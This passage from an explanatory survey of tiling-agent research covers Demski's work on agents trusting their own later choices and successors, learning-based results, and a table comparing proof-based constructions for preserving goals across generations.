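Demski's *understanding trust project update* (January 2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In the first paper, self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work as intended. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is closer to the naturalistic principle, because an action that isn't meant to modify the agent can still damage its hardware.

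*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption in line 2 by allowing the agent to underrate its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, so the error doesn't grow, and a self-modification can look better than leaving the code alone by at most ε. For the turbines, ε would be 0.05.

The document then considers an agent that faces the same choices over and over and learns from the payoffs. It derives that the agent's average error over all rounds so far shrinks toward zero. This can happen even if large errors continue forever, as long as they become rare enough. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The first million rounds contain only seven errors, but the agent would prefer to modify itself in each of those seven. If it can permanently change its code, it may need only one such round to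 do so.

The derivation at first also requires that the agent's present choice give it no evidence about its other choice. Without this condition, the agent can choose the worse action. Suppose action A yields 0.9 if the other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while action B yields 0.8 and 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that a bad other choice accompanies A and a good one accompanies B, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. It therefore takes B, although it could get 0.9 by taking A and forcing the other choice to be good.

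An agent can do without this condition if it commits to trying every combination of choices again and again, though less and less often. It doesn't have to actually modify itself, because under the fairness assumption it can learn what m is worth by doing a and later choosing c of its own accord. But it does have to try every combination, and the derivation assumes that each one keeps the same average payoff over time. That assumption fails if one combination wrecks a turbine, because the agent cannot then get the earlier payoffs back.

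The agent and its later versions also share one system of beliefs. The document lists as an open question what happens when the successor has its own system, even one with the same structure. A parent that builds a separate machine is in this position, so the learning results do not yet cover the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff designed their model for. On *Abram Demski*, a MATS page for prospective research trainees, Demski says there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

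### What each construction preserves

The table compares the main constructions. In all the proof-based ones, a parent can copy its goal exactly, but the approval rule also lets it install a successor with stricter requirements.

| Construction | Goal | Guarantee | Strength of theory | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tower, T+n | Can stay the same | Any goal, for n generations | Loses one layer per generation | Sound if T is |
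| 2013 sequence, T−n | Can stay the same | Provable for any goal without limit, but possibly false for "this eventually happens" | Declines, but always includes every PA+k | Consistent but unsound |
| Fallenstein and Christiano's sequence, C_n | Can stay the same | "This never happens" and some discounted utilities, without limit | Declines, but always includes PA | Sound |
| Łełyk and Walsh's sequence of 1-consistent theories over PA | Can stay the same | Also "this eventually happens", but the computation soon becomes infeasible | Always includes PA | Sound |
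| Theory with κ | Safety for κ more steps, counted afresh by each agent | Each agent proves κ more steps, and outsiders can infer lasting safety | Constant | Sound |
| Payor's Bot* | Every bot takes the chocolate | Outsiders who believe T is sound can infer it for every generation | Constant | Sound if T is |
| Suggester and verifier with a fallback | The parent's expected utility | At least as good as the parent's fallback, if the successor's theory is sound | Depends on the theories chosen | Depends on the theories chosen |
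| Updateless agents of 2025 | Fixed by assumption | None, though the agent does not prefer to modify itself | No proof theory involved | The agent may overrate its own choices |
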